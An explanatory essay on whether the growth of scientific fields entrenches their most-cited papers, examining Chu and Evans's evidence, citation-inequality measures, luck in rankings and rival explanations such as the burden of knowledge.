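# Does the growth of a scientific field fix attention on its established papers?

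## Citations, canons and the two claims about growing fields

Scientists publish several million papers a year, and at recent rates of growth that number doubles roughly every fourteen years. Specialists in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, disagree about how this growth affects new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, reported that when a field publishes more papers, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and those papers stay famous for longer. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, reported that papers and patents have become less likely to push science and technology in new directions since the middle of the twentieth century. Both results rest mainly on citation counts, so the argument about them is largely about what citations can measure.

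### What a citation records

A paper lists the earlier works that it draws on, disputes or mentions in passing. Each entry is a reference for the citing paper and a citation for the work listed. A work's citation count is the number of later documents that list it. This count is a limited measure of attention because a reference to a method the author used and a reference to a result the author thinks is mistaken each add one.

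Citation databases join these lists into a network. Chu and Evans used Web of Science, which was also the main source of papers for Park and colleagues. It began as the Science Citation Index in 1964. Clarivate, which owns the database, says in *Web of Science Core Collection* that it now holds more than 101 million records and 2.6 billion cited references from over 22,000 journals, plus conference proceedings and books. Clarivate stores each new document's reference list and tries to match every entry to a record already in the database.

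Milojević (2020), in *Practical method to reclassify Web of Science articles into unique subject categories*, used all 69 million Web of Science entries for 1900 to 2017 and found at least one recorded reference in 55 million. The other 14 million are zero-reference records. Some of these documents cite nothing, while others have reference lists that are missing from the database. Much of the later dispute over disruptive science is about how many records are missing their lists.

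Web of Science also sorts papers into about 250 subjects, but it assigns the subjects to journals, up to six each, and a paper takes the subjects of its journal. Milojević estimates that 40% of entries have more than one subject and that another 10% are in catch-all categories such as "Multidisciplinary Sciences", where *Nature* papers go whatever their topic. One comparison that Milojević cites suggests that sorting by journal could misplace almost half of all papers. Milojević instead reassigned each article to the most common subject among its references, and this was about 95% accurate in manual checks. Chu and Evans, however, used the standard subjects.

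Patents also cite earlier work, for a legal reason. The citations identify "prior art", meaning earlier inventions and publications that bear on whether the claimed invention is new. US applicants must disclose the relevant prior art they know of, and a patent office examiner then searches for more. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, studied every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003, the first years in which the office reported applicant and examiner citations separately. Examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents. A patent citation may therefore come from an examiner's search, and the inventor may never have read the document. This makes patent citations a weaker guide to inventors' attention than paper citations are to researchers' attention.

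### Field size, canon and concentration

Field size is the number of papers published in a field in one year. Chu and Evans treated each Web of Science subject as a field, which gave them 241 fields, and they counted only the citations a paper received from new papers in the same subject. Some of these fields are very large; electrical and electronic engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to about 100,000. One objection is that nobody reads that many papers, and that an antenna designer follows only the few hundred a year on antennas. Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen in smaller specialties, but reply that the subjects closely match the divisions between journals and between university departments, and that reading lists, course sequences and promotions follow the same lines. This seems a fair answer for how people are trained and hired, but it is less convincing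 for what they read in an ordinary week, and the errors in sorting papers by journal weaken it further.

A field's canon is the small set of most-cited papers that the field treats as common knowledge. Researchers have to choose a cutoff, and Chu and Evans used the top 50 papers for some tests and the top 0.1% for others. Entrenchment, which Chu and Evans call ossification, means that the same papers stay at the top of the citation ranking year after year.

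A canon defined by citations can include widely used methods as well as great ideas. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), an editorial on Chu and Evans's paper, notes that the most-cited paper in science, as of a 2014 count, introduced a way to measure protein. As more scientists use a method, its paper gains citations without the field becoming less open to new ideas. The editorial rejects this explanation for physics because the top papers in one journal, *Applied Physics Letters*, are not method papers. But the explanation fits Chu and Evans's own example from molecular biology well. The most-cited article in that field, published in 1976, describes another protein test. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that they could hardly call the field stagnant.

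Citation concentration is how unequally a field's citations are shared among its papers. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper out of very many has them all. To compute it, take the difference in citations between every pair of papers, add the differences up, and divide by the number of papers times the total number of citations:

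$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

If five papers have 40, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations, the ten pairwise differences add up to 160. Dividing that by the number of papers times their total citations (5 × 50 = 250) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.64. If each paper had 10 citations, the coefficient would be 0.

The result depends on which papers are counted. Adding five uncited papers to the five above raises the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.82, although the original five have the same citations as before. A growing field that adds many uncited papers can therefore look more concentrated without any change in how its readers treat the older work.

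Entrenchment needs a different measure, because a field can be very unequal and still have new papers at the top each year. The Spearman rank correlation compares two rankings of the same items. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $d$ as the change in a paper's rank from one year to the next, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

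The table follows the same five papers into two possible next years.

| Paper | Citations this year | Next year, if little changes | Next year, if much changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation with this year | | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In the first case, only B and C trade places. Each moves one rank, so the squared changes add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. In the second case, C jumps from third to first and every other paper also moves. The squared changes add up to 14 and the correlation drops to 0.3, although concentration is the same throughout.

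B and C trade places in the ranking because of one citation each. Chance alone will reshuffle the ranking when papers have only a handful of citations, but mostly won't when they have thousands. Rank correlations would therefore differ somewhat between small and large fields even if scientists in both chose their references in the same way.

### How fast the literature is growing

Jisc, a British digital services body for universities, and the scientific publisher Elsevier estimate in *Drivers of Article Growth* that the world produced about 500,000 articles in 1975 and over 4 million in 2025. Growth over the past decade averaged 5.1% a year. *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), counts 2.19 million science and engineering articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, a similar growth rate of about 4.9% a year. Authors in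 China and India account for most of that increase.

Other counts differ because they depend on the database and on what qualifies as an article. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) reports growth of 5.5% a year in Web of Science from 2000 to 2021, and cites other studies with rates of 8 to 9% since the 1980s. It also cites a fall of 5% in 2023, a year in which the NCSES count rose by more than 1%. Not every article contributes to knowledge, either. NCSES warns that the output of paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them, is reportedly doubling every 18 months.

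In the 1960s, Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of scientometrics, described the exponential growth of science and expected it to run out of money and people within a century. The number of papers per reader matters more for attention. In the mostly wealthy countries that Tijssen and colleagues studied, publications roughly tripled between 2000 and 2021 while the number of university researchers doubled. Output per researcher rose from 2.0 papers a year to 3.3, so each researcher has more to read.

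Many people in research policy welcome the growth. Times Higher Education's *Eightfold increase in research papers 'largely a positive sign'* (2026) reports that researchers have dismissed limiting the number of articles, and that the rise reflects investment in research. Chu and Evans also think a cap would be impractical, but they doubt that more papers mean faster progress.

### A claim about size and a claim about time

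Chu and Evans claim that the more papers a field publishes in a year, the more firmly entrenched its top papers are and the harder it is for a new paper to join them. Their evidence comes from 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014.

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Park and colleagues claimed that the average paper or patent has become less disruptive over the decades. They measured disruption with the CD index, which runs from -1 to 1. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain the idea behind the index in *Disruption eruption*. If later papers cite a work without also citing its references, the work has apparently broken with what came before. In August 2026, critics argued in *Nature* that the measured decline partly reflects records that list no references. According to INSEAD, the business school that led the research team, Park and colleagues replied the same day that a large decline remains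 when they use the critics' own data and model.

People often treat the two claims as one, partly because most fields have grown over time. Suppose one field published 1,000 papers a year in 1970 and still does, while another grew from 1,000 to 100,000. If size is the cause, the canon should have hardened only in the second field. If the cause is something that affects all of science, such as the longer training researchers now need to reach the frontier, it should have hardened in both. A graph of average disruptiveness by year can't distinguish these explanations. Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes within the same year and included both size and time in their statistical models. They report that size matters even after accounting for time, but say they cannot rule out other causes. Large fields differ from small ones in many ways besides size, and comparing them within a single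 year doesn't control for those differences.

The two claims also concern different outcomes. Entrenchment is about which papers are at the top of the ranking, while disruptiveness is about whether a new work displaces the work it built on. The 1976 protein test could stay first in that ranking for another forty years even as biologists overturn one theory after another.

Park and colleagues provide direct evidence that one claim can be true without the other. They tested whether the stock of accumulated papers in a field (a running total, so not the same as field size) predicts disruptiveness. A larger stock went with more disruption for papers but less for patents. So, at least in science, disruptiveness can fall over time without the accumulation of papers causing the decline.

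Errors in the data also affect the two claims differently. Milojević found that the share of articles with usable references rises with publication year, probably in part because the database's staff have matched recent references more completely. A comparison between 1950 and 2010 therefore mixes changes in science with changes in record-keeping, while comparing two fields in the same year largely avoids this problem. However, two of the six predictions that Chu and Evans tested concern disruptiveness and use an index closely related to the one behind the claim about time. If this kind of index proved faulty, the claim about time would lose its main evidence, and the claim about size would lose those two tests but keep its evidence on concentration and rankings.

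The question also comes up for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, because the field is young and growing fast. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. If growth entrenches a field's top papers, AI safety's early agendas (lines of research, each with its own problem, methods and founding texts) could remain influential because they came first, whether or not they are the right ones.

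## Theory: why more papers might mean fewer new ideas at the top

Chu and Evans argue that a field replaces its top papers more slowly as it grows, even though more papers mean more chances of an important one. Their argument builds on an older theory of how papers become famous, but that theory alone gives no reason to think that field size matters.

### Cumulative advantage

In interviews cited in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, Nobel laureates repeatedly said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or independently make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

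Twenty years later, Merton gave an example with citation counts in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. The population geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in the same journal issue. They had shared the work equally and took turns as first author. Scientists cited the paper with Hubby's name first about 310 times and the one with Lewontin's first about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby blamed the Matthew effect for the difference, because Lewontin was better known among population geneticists. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's applied it to natural populations, so readers may also have found the results more useful than the method.

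Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), turned the idea into a model that applies to papers as well as people. A paper that already has $k$ citations receives the next one with probability proportional to $k + 1$:

$$P(\text{next citation goes to paper } i) = \frac{k_i + 1}{\sum_j (k_j + 1)}$$

The added 1 stands for publication, which Price counts as a paper's first citation. Without it, an uncited paper could never be cited. Network scientists call this kind of rule preferential attachment. Price's rule follows only the first half of the verse from Matthew, since papers with citations gain more, but papers that get no new citations keep the ones they have.

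In a field of three papers with 99, 9 and 0 citations, the weights are 100, 10 and 1. These add up to 111, so the leader has a 100/111 chance (90%) of receiving the next citation. The second paper has a 9% chance and the uncited paper just under 1%. On average, the next 111 citations would split 100, 10 and 1. The leader would then be 180 citations ahead of the second paper instead of 90, but would still receive 90% of new citations.

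If 99 more uncited papers are added, each with a weight of 1, the total rises to 210 and the leader's chance falls to 100/210, or about 48%. The 100 uncited papers together now have the same chance as the leader. Under this rule, adding many new papers makes the top paper less likely to be cited next.

New papers also bring new references, many of which go to the leader. Price's full model accounts for this by adding papers one at a time, each with the same average number of references. The citation counts settle into a stable distribution in which a few papers have a great many citations and most have hardly any. How unequal it is depends on the average number of citations per paper, not on how many papers there are or how fast they arrive. Longer reference lists would therefore concentrate citations further, but a larger field with equally long lists would end up about as unequal as a small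 one. Cumulative advantage favors early papers in fields of every size, so something else has to explain why large fields would be more entrenched.

Newcomers also rise through cumulative advantage. Johan Chu's thesis *Durable Dominance* (2014), which is mainly about companies and their directors, illustrates this with Bill Gates's fortune, then about $70 billion. If everyone could gain or lose only $1,000 a day, a penniless student who gained every day for fifty years would have less than $20 million, and Gates would still be far richer. The student could catch up only if small fortunes could grow in proportion to their size, which is also how the rich get richer. A new paper likewise depends on its first ten citations to attract the next ten. Chu and Evans argue that large fields interrupt this early growth for two reasons.

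### Overloaded readers

Suppose each researcher can read 200 new papers a year and picks them at random. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, each researcher reads 20% of the new work, and any two will have about 40 papers in common. In a field that publishes 100,000, each reads 0.2%, and two researchers will have an average of 0.4 papers in common. If the number of researchers has grown along with the number of papers, each paper still has as many readers as before. But those readers are now about 0.2% of the field instead of 20%, so a new paper can hardly become common knowledge through ordinary reading.

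Researchers then need shortcuts to decide what to read. Merton noted in 1968 that a chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that about half the reports in core psychology journals reached 1% of psychologists or fewer in their first couple of months. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, psychologists based 15 to 23% of their choices of articles on the author's identity. Merton expected the Matthew effect to strengthen as the literature grew, because readers would rely more on reputation.

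Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers and reviewers use the canon as their main shortcut, judging a new paper by its relation to papers they already know. These readers and reviewers are less likely to publish, read or cite an idea that fits none of those papers. Authors therefore tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas they could not present this way. New papers then disproportionately cite the papers that are already most cited.

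Real researchers do not pick papers at random, though, and many mainly follow their own specialty. If the specialties stay small, new ideas could become well known there as easily as before. Only the ranking of papers across the whole field would stop changing, because the papers known in every specialty would mostly be old and general. Overload therefore seems a greater threat to ideas that need the whole field's attention than to ideas that one specialty can adopt.

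Chu earlier made a similar argument about markets. Chu argued that a customer can compare a leading firm with ten close rivals but not with a hundred, so a crowd of new rivals helps the leader. In data on US mutual funds from 1980 to 2010, Chu found that the arrival of a similar fund reduced the money later flowing into 96.5% of existing funds, while the top 1.3% gained almost $70 million each on average. This is good evidence that crowding can help a leader, but it applies only partly to science, because an author can cite both a famous paper and a new one, whereas an investor can't put the same dollar into two funds.

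### Ideas that arrive too fast

Chu and Evans's other reason is that new ideas interfere with one another. They explain this with the sandpile, a standard model in physics. If grains fall onto a pile one at a time and the sand settles after each, the pile eventually reaches a state in which a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile. When grains fall too quickly, small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far. In a field, each new paper is like a grain that might start an avalanche, but its idea needs time to pass from reader to reader. When many papers come out in the same year, those readers may turn to other new ideas first.

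For the effect of speed, they cite Adami and Chu, in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* (2002). Adami and Chu modeled groups, such as organisms that share a genotype, in which each member produces $m$ new members on average. They showed that

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + R_c/R_p}$$

where $R_c$ is the rate at which competing groups appear and $R_p$ is the rate at which existing groups grow. When $m$ is below 1, a group that starts with one member reaches an average total of $1/(1-m)$ members before it dies out. If competitors appear at a hundredth of the rate of growth, that total is 101. At a tenth it is 11, and when the two rates are equal it is only 2.

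Adami and Chu compared their model with simulated organisms and with the fossil record of marine animals. Applying it to papers requires two more assumptions, both doubtful. The first is that the number of readers stays roughly constant, as the formula requires, but a growing field also gains readers. If ideas gain new readers as fast as rivals appear, neither the ratio nor the spread of each idea changes. The second is that every new paper competes with the others, but many help each other, as when ten papers use a new method and spread it further than one would.

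### The six predictions

From these two mechanisms, Chu and Evans derive six predictions. Compared with a year in which it publishes few papers, when a field publishes many:

1. New citations are more likely to go to the most-cited papers.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes little from year to year.
3. A new paper is less likely ever to enter the canon.
4. The new papers that do enter it do not get there by gathering citations gradually.
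5. A larger share of new papers develop existing ideas, and a smaller share disrupt them.
6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

The third prediction could come true simply because the canon has a fixed size. If the canon is always the top 50 papers and a field grows a hundredfold, the average paper's odds of getting in fall a hundredfold, regardless of how readers behave. Defining the canon as the top 0.1% of papers avoids most of this problem, because the number of places grows with the field.

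The fourth prediction is the most distinctive. In a small field, a researcher finds a new paper and cites it, which leads others to it, and over the years the paper may become one of the most cited. If crowding prevents this gradual rise, the only new papers to enter the canon will be those that win wide attention almost at once. If old papers stayed on top simply because they were better, there would be no obvious reason to expect this.

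### Rival explanations

Chu and Evans report that citation records support all six predictions. But other processes could produce some of the same patterns. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses one of them, the maturing of fields. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a fruitful canon, which then attracts researchers and lets the field grow. In that case the canon causes the growth, and large fields have stable canons because those canons are good. Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out directly, but they doubt that any initial canon could suffice for many decades of research.

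In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. Jones found that inventors were making their first invention later in life, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. People who know only a small part of a field may be less able to overturn its central ideas.

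Reference lists also show signs of a growing burden. In *Research Explosion*, He, Sun and Lu (2023) studied 60.8 million papers from 1960 to 2015 and found that the lists grew longer and that the oldest work on them grew older. Authors may have to know more, or online databases may have made old papers easier to find, as He and colleagues suggest for the years after 2000. They also report that in 15 of 20 fields, papers received fewer citations as the total literature grew. But they measured the literature by a single worldwide total for each year, so they can't separate the effect of growth from that of anything else that changed over time.

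Scientists may also have made the easier discoveries first. Chu and Evans cite evidence that similar scientific gains now take much more effort and money, and they ask whether researchers are missing new paradigms because they are stuck in overworked areas. A shortage of easy discoveries would explain that evidence equally well.

These explanations would lead to different results if a field's yearly output suddenly jumped and later fell back:

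| Explanation | After the jump | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Overload and crowding | Citations soon shift toward the canon | The canon loosens |
| Maturing of the field | Little change, because the canon settled before the growth | Little change while the canon stays fruitful |
| Burden of knowledge | Trained researchers cite much as before; newcomers train longer as knowledge builds up | No relief, because there is just as much to learn |
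| Easier discoveries first | New ideas become rarer only as researchers use up the easy problems | No relief, because the remaining problems are just as hard |

The jump would need an outside cause, such as a change in government funding. Otherwise, the new researchers might have joined the field because its established papers were exciting. Chu and Evans report that experienced authors cite the top papers more as their field grows, which fits overload better than the burden of knowledge. But those experienced authors were not responding to a sudden jump, and other things changed during their careers.

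The explanations also differ on whether good new ideas are rare or neglected. The burden of knowledge and the shortage of easy discoveries make them rare, while crowding stops readers from noticing them. Researchers can't tell a neglected idea from a poor one by its citation count. For the Matthew effect, Merton suggested avoiding this problem by comparing how quickly others cite two scientists of unequal rank who made the same discovery independently. The same method could work for field size. If two teams published the same result, one in a crowded field and one in a quiet field, and only the paper in the quiet field became well known in its field, a lack of good ideas could not explain the difference. Such pairs would be hard to find, and the two fields would need to have similar uses for the result.

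### What a shared canon is good for

Even if large fields have more stable canons, that stability may help them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a field advances faster once its members share a paradigm, meaning a set of accepted achievements that shows them which problems to work on and how. One of his examples was eighteenth-century research on electricity. Before Benjamin Franklin's theory won acceptance, each writer had to rebuild the foundations of the subject. Afterwards, researchers could take the foundations for granted and study chosen problems in much greater detail. Kuhn also thought that a shared paradigm helps a field find its own mistakes, because researchers notice an anomaly only when they know precisely what to expect.

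Merton saw a similar benefit in fame. Other people had also had many of Freud's ideas, but it took someone of Freud's stature to focus psychologists' attention on them. Merton was equally clear about the harm done when reputation replaces judgment. The Royal Society rejected a paper on molecular velocity by the little-known John Waterston as "nothing but nonsense", though the paper later became a classic.

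Kuhn's defense applies to a canon that is eventually replaced. In his account, anomalies build up until enough researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and turn to a rival. Chu and Evans fear that in a very large field, no rival would ever hold enough people's attention for that to happen.

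## Citation records: do larger fields concentrate attention?

Chu and Evans tested their six predictions on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared fields and years with few papers to those with many, and found all six predicted patterns. It is less clear how much these patterns reflect scientists' response to crowding, because several of the measures would change as a field grew even if scientists kept choosing their references in the same way.

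### What changed in larger fields

Electrical and electronic engineering provides the most detailed example. As the field grew, its top papers took a larger share of each year's citations:

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | To the top 1% | To the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

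The Gini coefficient was around 0.5 in the largest fields, and lower in small ones.

The rankings also became more stable as fields grew. Chu and Evans predict a rank correlation of 0.25 between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. One reason is that in fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers received as many citations as the year before, on average. Papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer, and papers further down received up to a quarter fewer. In small fields, citations to the top papers fell about as fast as citations to the rest.

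A new paper was less likely to ever reach the top 0.1%, even for a single year, when more papers came out alongside it. Papers that did reach it got there faster in larger fields. For papers from 1980, the predicted median time was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. These two estimates are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to a single year's data, but they support the most distinctive of the six predictions, that successful papers in large fields do not build up their citations gradually.

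New papers in large fields were less disruptive. Chu and Evans predict that 49% of new papers have a disruption score above zero in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in a field with 100,000. Across the same field sizes, the share that ranked among the most disruptive 5% of all papers fell from 8.8% to 3.6% to 0.6%.

### Separating size from time

Most fields have grown over the decades, so a comparison of small and large fields is partly a comparison of the 1960s with the 2010s. In their supplement, Chu and Evans use a regression to separate the two for the rank correlation. It gives each subject its own baseline, so that a subject is compared only with itself at other sizes, and it controls for the calendar year:

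$$\text{rank correlation} = \text{subject baseline} + 0.09 \log_{10}(\text{field size}) + 0.006 \times \text{year}$$

With the controls, a tenfold increase in field size therefore adds 0.09 to the rank correlation, about as much as 15 years of aging. The headline correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.74 over two tenfold increases, or about 0.25 for each, so the controlled effect is only a little more than a third as large.

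A field growing 5% a year, close to the recent rate for science as a whole, takes about 47 years to grow tenfold. By these estimates, its rank correlation would rise over that time by 0.09 because the field is larger and by about 0.28 because of other changes, which could include longer reference lists, better search tools and more complete databases.

The effect of size seems distinct from a general trend over time. It stays at 0.09 when Chu and Evans give each calendar year its own level, which removes anything that affected all subjects equally. In biochemistry and molecular biology, size and year were only weakly correlated (0.32), and the citation patterns were similar to those in other large fields. But these checks cannot rule out that each subject matured at its own pace as it grew. The regression also covers only the rank correlation, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in disruptiveness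 is due to size.

In the supplement, Chu and Evans also examined whether researchers change their citation habits as a field grows or newcomers bring different ones. For electrical engineering, they compared each author's references across years. When the field was ten times larger, a reference was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a top 0.1% paper and about 2 points less likely to go to a paper in the bottom half. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when an author first published, so longtime researchers apparently changed their habits too.

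However, in the same regressions, with field size held constant, an author became about 0.3 points less likely each year to cite a top 1% paper and 0.5 points more likely to cite one from the bottom half. Over seven years, the decline would cancel the effect of tenfold growth on citations to the top 1%. Few fields grow tenfold in seven years, so these estimates imply that most veterans cited the top 1% less as their careers went on. For the top 0.1%, the yearly change rounds to zero. The finding therefore supports a small effect of crowding on individual authors, but not a general shift among veterans toward the canon.

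### How counting changes the Gini coefficient

In most years, most papers in a field receive no citations, so the bottom half of all papers should have a share close to zero. The 43.7% share in Chu and Evans's electrical engineering figures makes sense only if they left out papers that nobody cited that year, and if nearly all the rest had a single citation.

Leaving out uncited papers can make concentration appear to rise even when scientists' preference for well-known papers hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of a field's papers are obscure and 10% are well known, and that scientists are always ten times as likely to cite a well-known paper as an obscure one. At first, the expected number of citations a year is 0.1 for an obscure paper and 1 for a well-known one. Later, citations per paper grow tenfold, raising those numbers to 1 and 10. The table shows what a researcher would measure if chance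 decided the exact counts.

| | Few citations | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one citation | 15% | 67% |
| Gini coefficient, all papers | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Gini coefficient, cited papers only | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Bottom half's share, cited papers only | 39% | 18% |
| Top 1%'s share, cited papers only | 3% | 6% |

Scientists' preferences are the same in both columns, yet one Gini coefficient falls and the other rises. When citations are scarce, almost every cited paper has just one, so cited papers look nearly equal. When citations are plentiful, well-known papers can receive many more than one. With still more citations, both coefficients would approach 0.43, the inequality in the preferences.

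The last two rows resemble the changes in electrical engineering, where the bottom half's share fell from 44% to about 20% and the top 1%'s share roughly doubled. The real changes are therefore weak evidence that scientists came to prefer top papers more strongly. The resemblance does not prove that those changes were an artifact, since the example has invented numbers and no superstar papers.

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, studied the opposite bias, which appears when uncited papers are included. They simulated fields in which the top 1% of papers were 64 times as likely to receive a citation as those in the bottom 70%. They varied only the numbers of papers and citations, using the real totals for 1996 to 2014. The Gini coefficient fell as the totals rose, even though citing behavior stayed the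 same.

Kim and colleagues' correction reduces every year to the same number of papers and citations. If a field had 1,000 papers and 2,000 citations in the first year, and 5,000 papers and 20,000 citations in a later one, they would randomly draw 1,000 of the 5,000 papers, then 2,000 of the citations to those papers, and compute the Gini coefficient from this sample. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results removes most of the random variation. When they applied the correction to their simulations, the false trend disappeared.

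Kim and colleagues then applied the correction to real papers in health, the social sciences, the humanities, and mathematics and computer science. Inequality seemed to have fallen in most fields without the correction, but hardly changed with it, except for a decline in health before about 2006. They also reduced three of the fields to 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations a year. Health had published almost five times as many papers as the social sciences, but the two had similar Gini coefficients after this adjustment. Mathematics and computer science was slightly more concentrated than either, and its top papers may have gained a little in recent years.

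This is the best available evidence that a larger field does not necessarily divide its citations more unequally. The trends over time were largely the same when Kim and colleagues counted each paper's citations over four or six years instead of two. But they compared papers only with others published in the same year, so their results provide little evidence about entrenchment. If a growing field gave more and more of its citations to papers from the 1970s, this measure would not detect it.

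Researchers still use uncorrected measures of citation inequality. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) computes a yearly Gini coefficient for computer science from cited papers alone. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) drops the most-cited 1% and the least-cited 1% of papers, and finds more citation inequality among preprints than among journal articles. Dropping those papers limits the influence of extreme cases but does not make groups with different average citation counts comparable.

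### Luck in the rankings

Entrenchment is the more important claim, and the main evidence for it is the rank correlation. Luck complicates this evidence because it affects citation counts. If many authors each have a small, independent chance of citing a paper, its yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. The count typically differs from the average by about 4 or 5 citations (22%) for a paper that averages 20 a year, and by 20 citations (5%) for one that averages 400.

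If two papers average 20 and 24 citations a year, a 20% difference, the less popular one will receive more citations than the other in about 27% of years, and the chance that their order reverses from one year to the next is about 40%. If they average 400 and 480, also a 20% difference, both figures are below 1%.

The same reasoning works for a whole list. Let $\mu$ be the average number of citations that papers on the list can expect, and let $c$ be how much their true popularity varies, as a fraction of that average. If no paper's popularity ever changes, the correlation between two years' counts is

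$$r = \frac{c^2 \mu}{1 + c^2 \mu}$$

With $c$ at 0.25, the correlation is 0.56 for a list averaging 20 citations per paper and 0.96 for one averaging 400. The formula is for an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, but the two usually behave alike. Luck alone can thus produce a rise of 0.40, while Chu and Evans report a rise of 0.49 between small and large fields.

Their figures suggest that real citation counts are low enough for this to matter. If each paper in the bottom half of electrical engineering had one citation, those in the top 0.1% averaged about 17 a year when the field published 10,000 papers and about 140 when it published 100,000. Most of the 241 subjects are smaller than electrical engineering, so their top papers probably have fewer citations. Citations also tend to come in clusters, for example when one research group publishes several papers at once, so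 the counts are less predictable than the Poisson distribution implies.

Controlling for the subject and the year does not solve this problem, because luck matters less as the field grows. The remaining effect of 0.09 per tenfold increase is small enough that luck could account for all of it. Longer reference lists also give top papers more citations, so they may account for part of the time trend.

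Luck also affects two of the other results. A paper that enters the top 1% because of one lucky year will usually lose citations the next year. This happens more often in small fields, so their top papers would seem to fade faster even if their popularity never changed. A paper counts as having reached the top 0.1% if it was there for a single year, so more papers will get there by luck in a field with low citation counts.

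The speed of success is harder to explain by luck. Luck could let a paper in a small field reach the top many years after publication, which would raise the median time for small fields, but it would not easily explain why papers in large fields reach the top in under a year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a similar pattern in computer vision, where the average time for highly cited papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. But 100 citations are easier to get when more papers are being published. Chu and Evans avoid that problem by using a relative threshold, so their result is better evidence that papers now succeed early or not at all.

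### Subjects that are too broad

A subject that combines many specialties will also have steadier rankings. Suppose 100 specialties each publish 1,000 papers a year. The top 50 papers in a single specialty include many with only a few citations, so their order changes a lot from year to year. If a database merges all 100 specialties into one subject, the top 50 will contain only the most cited papers, on average one for every two specialties. These papers have far more citations than most of those in a single specialty's top 50, so their order changes less. The merged subject will look more entrenched than any of its parts, even though specialists read and cite the same papers as before.

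The same thing happens over time if a subject grows by adding specialties, even with a separate baseline for each subject. Chu and Evans say that studying the specialties themselves would require better ways to classify papers.

Merging also affects concentration, because specialties differ in how many references their papers contain. Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, examined 4.4 million articles in 22 broad fields and estimated that such differences between fields accounted for 14% of overall citation inequality. The differences within one subject are probably smaller, so merging's effect on concentration seems a smaller problem for Chu and Evans than its effect on rankings.

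### Has attention narrowed over time?

A separate debate, which began with online journals, concerns whether citations have become more concentrated over time, regardless of field size. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) linked a database of 34 million articles to records of when journal issues went online. As more issues became available, authors cited newer articles and fewer different ones. Evans, who later studied field size with Chu, suggested that searching online and following links leads researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion.

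Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, followed 27 million papers for two and five years after publication and found that citations had become less concentrated. In the early 1970s, about half of papers received a citation within two years. By 2005, about 80% of medical papers did, along with 60% in the natural sciences and engineering. In 1990, the most-cited 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations to that year's papers. In 2005, the same share of citations went to the most-cited 33%. In medicine and the natural sciences, however, citations became more concentrated between the 1960s and about 1990.

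Larivière and colleagues considered this practically irrefutable, but the two studies measured different things. Evans estimated how citations changed when particular journals went online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend and had no data on online access. Online access could have narrowed attention while something else, such as longer reference lists, broadened it by more.

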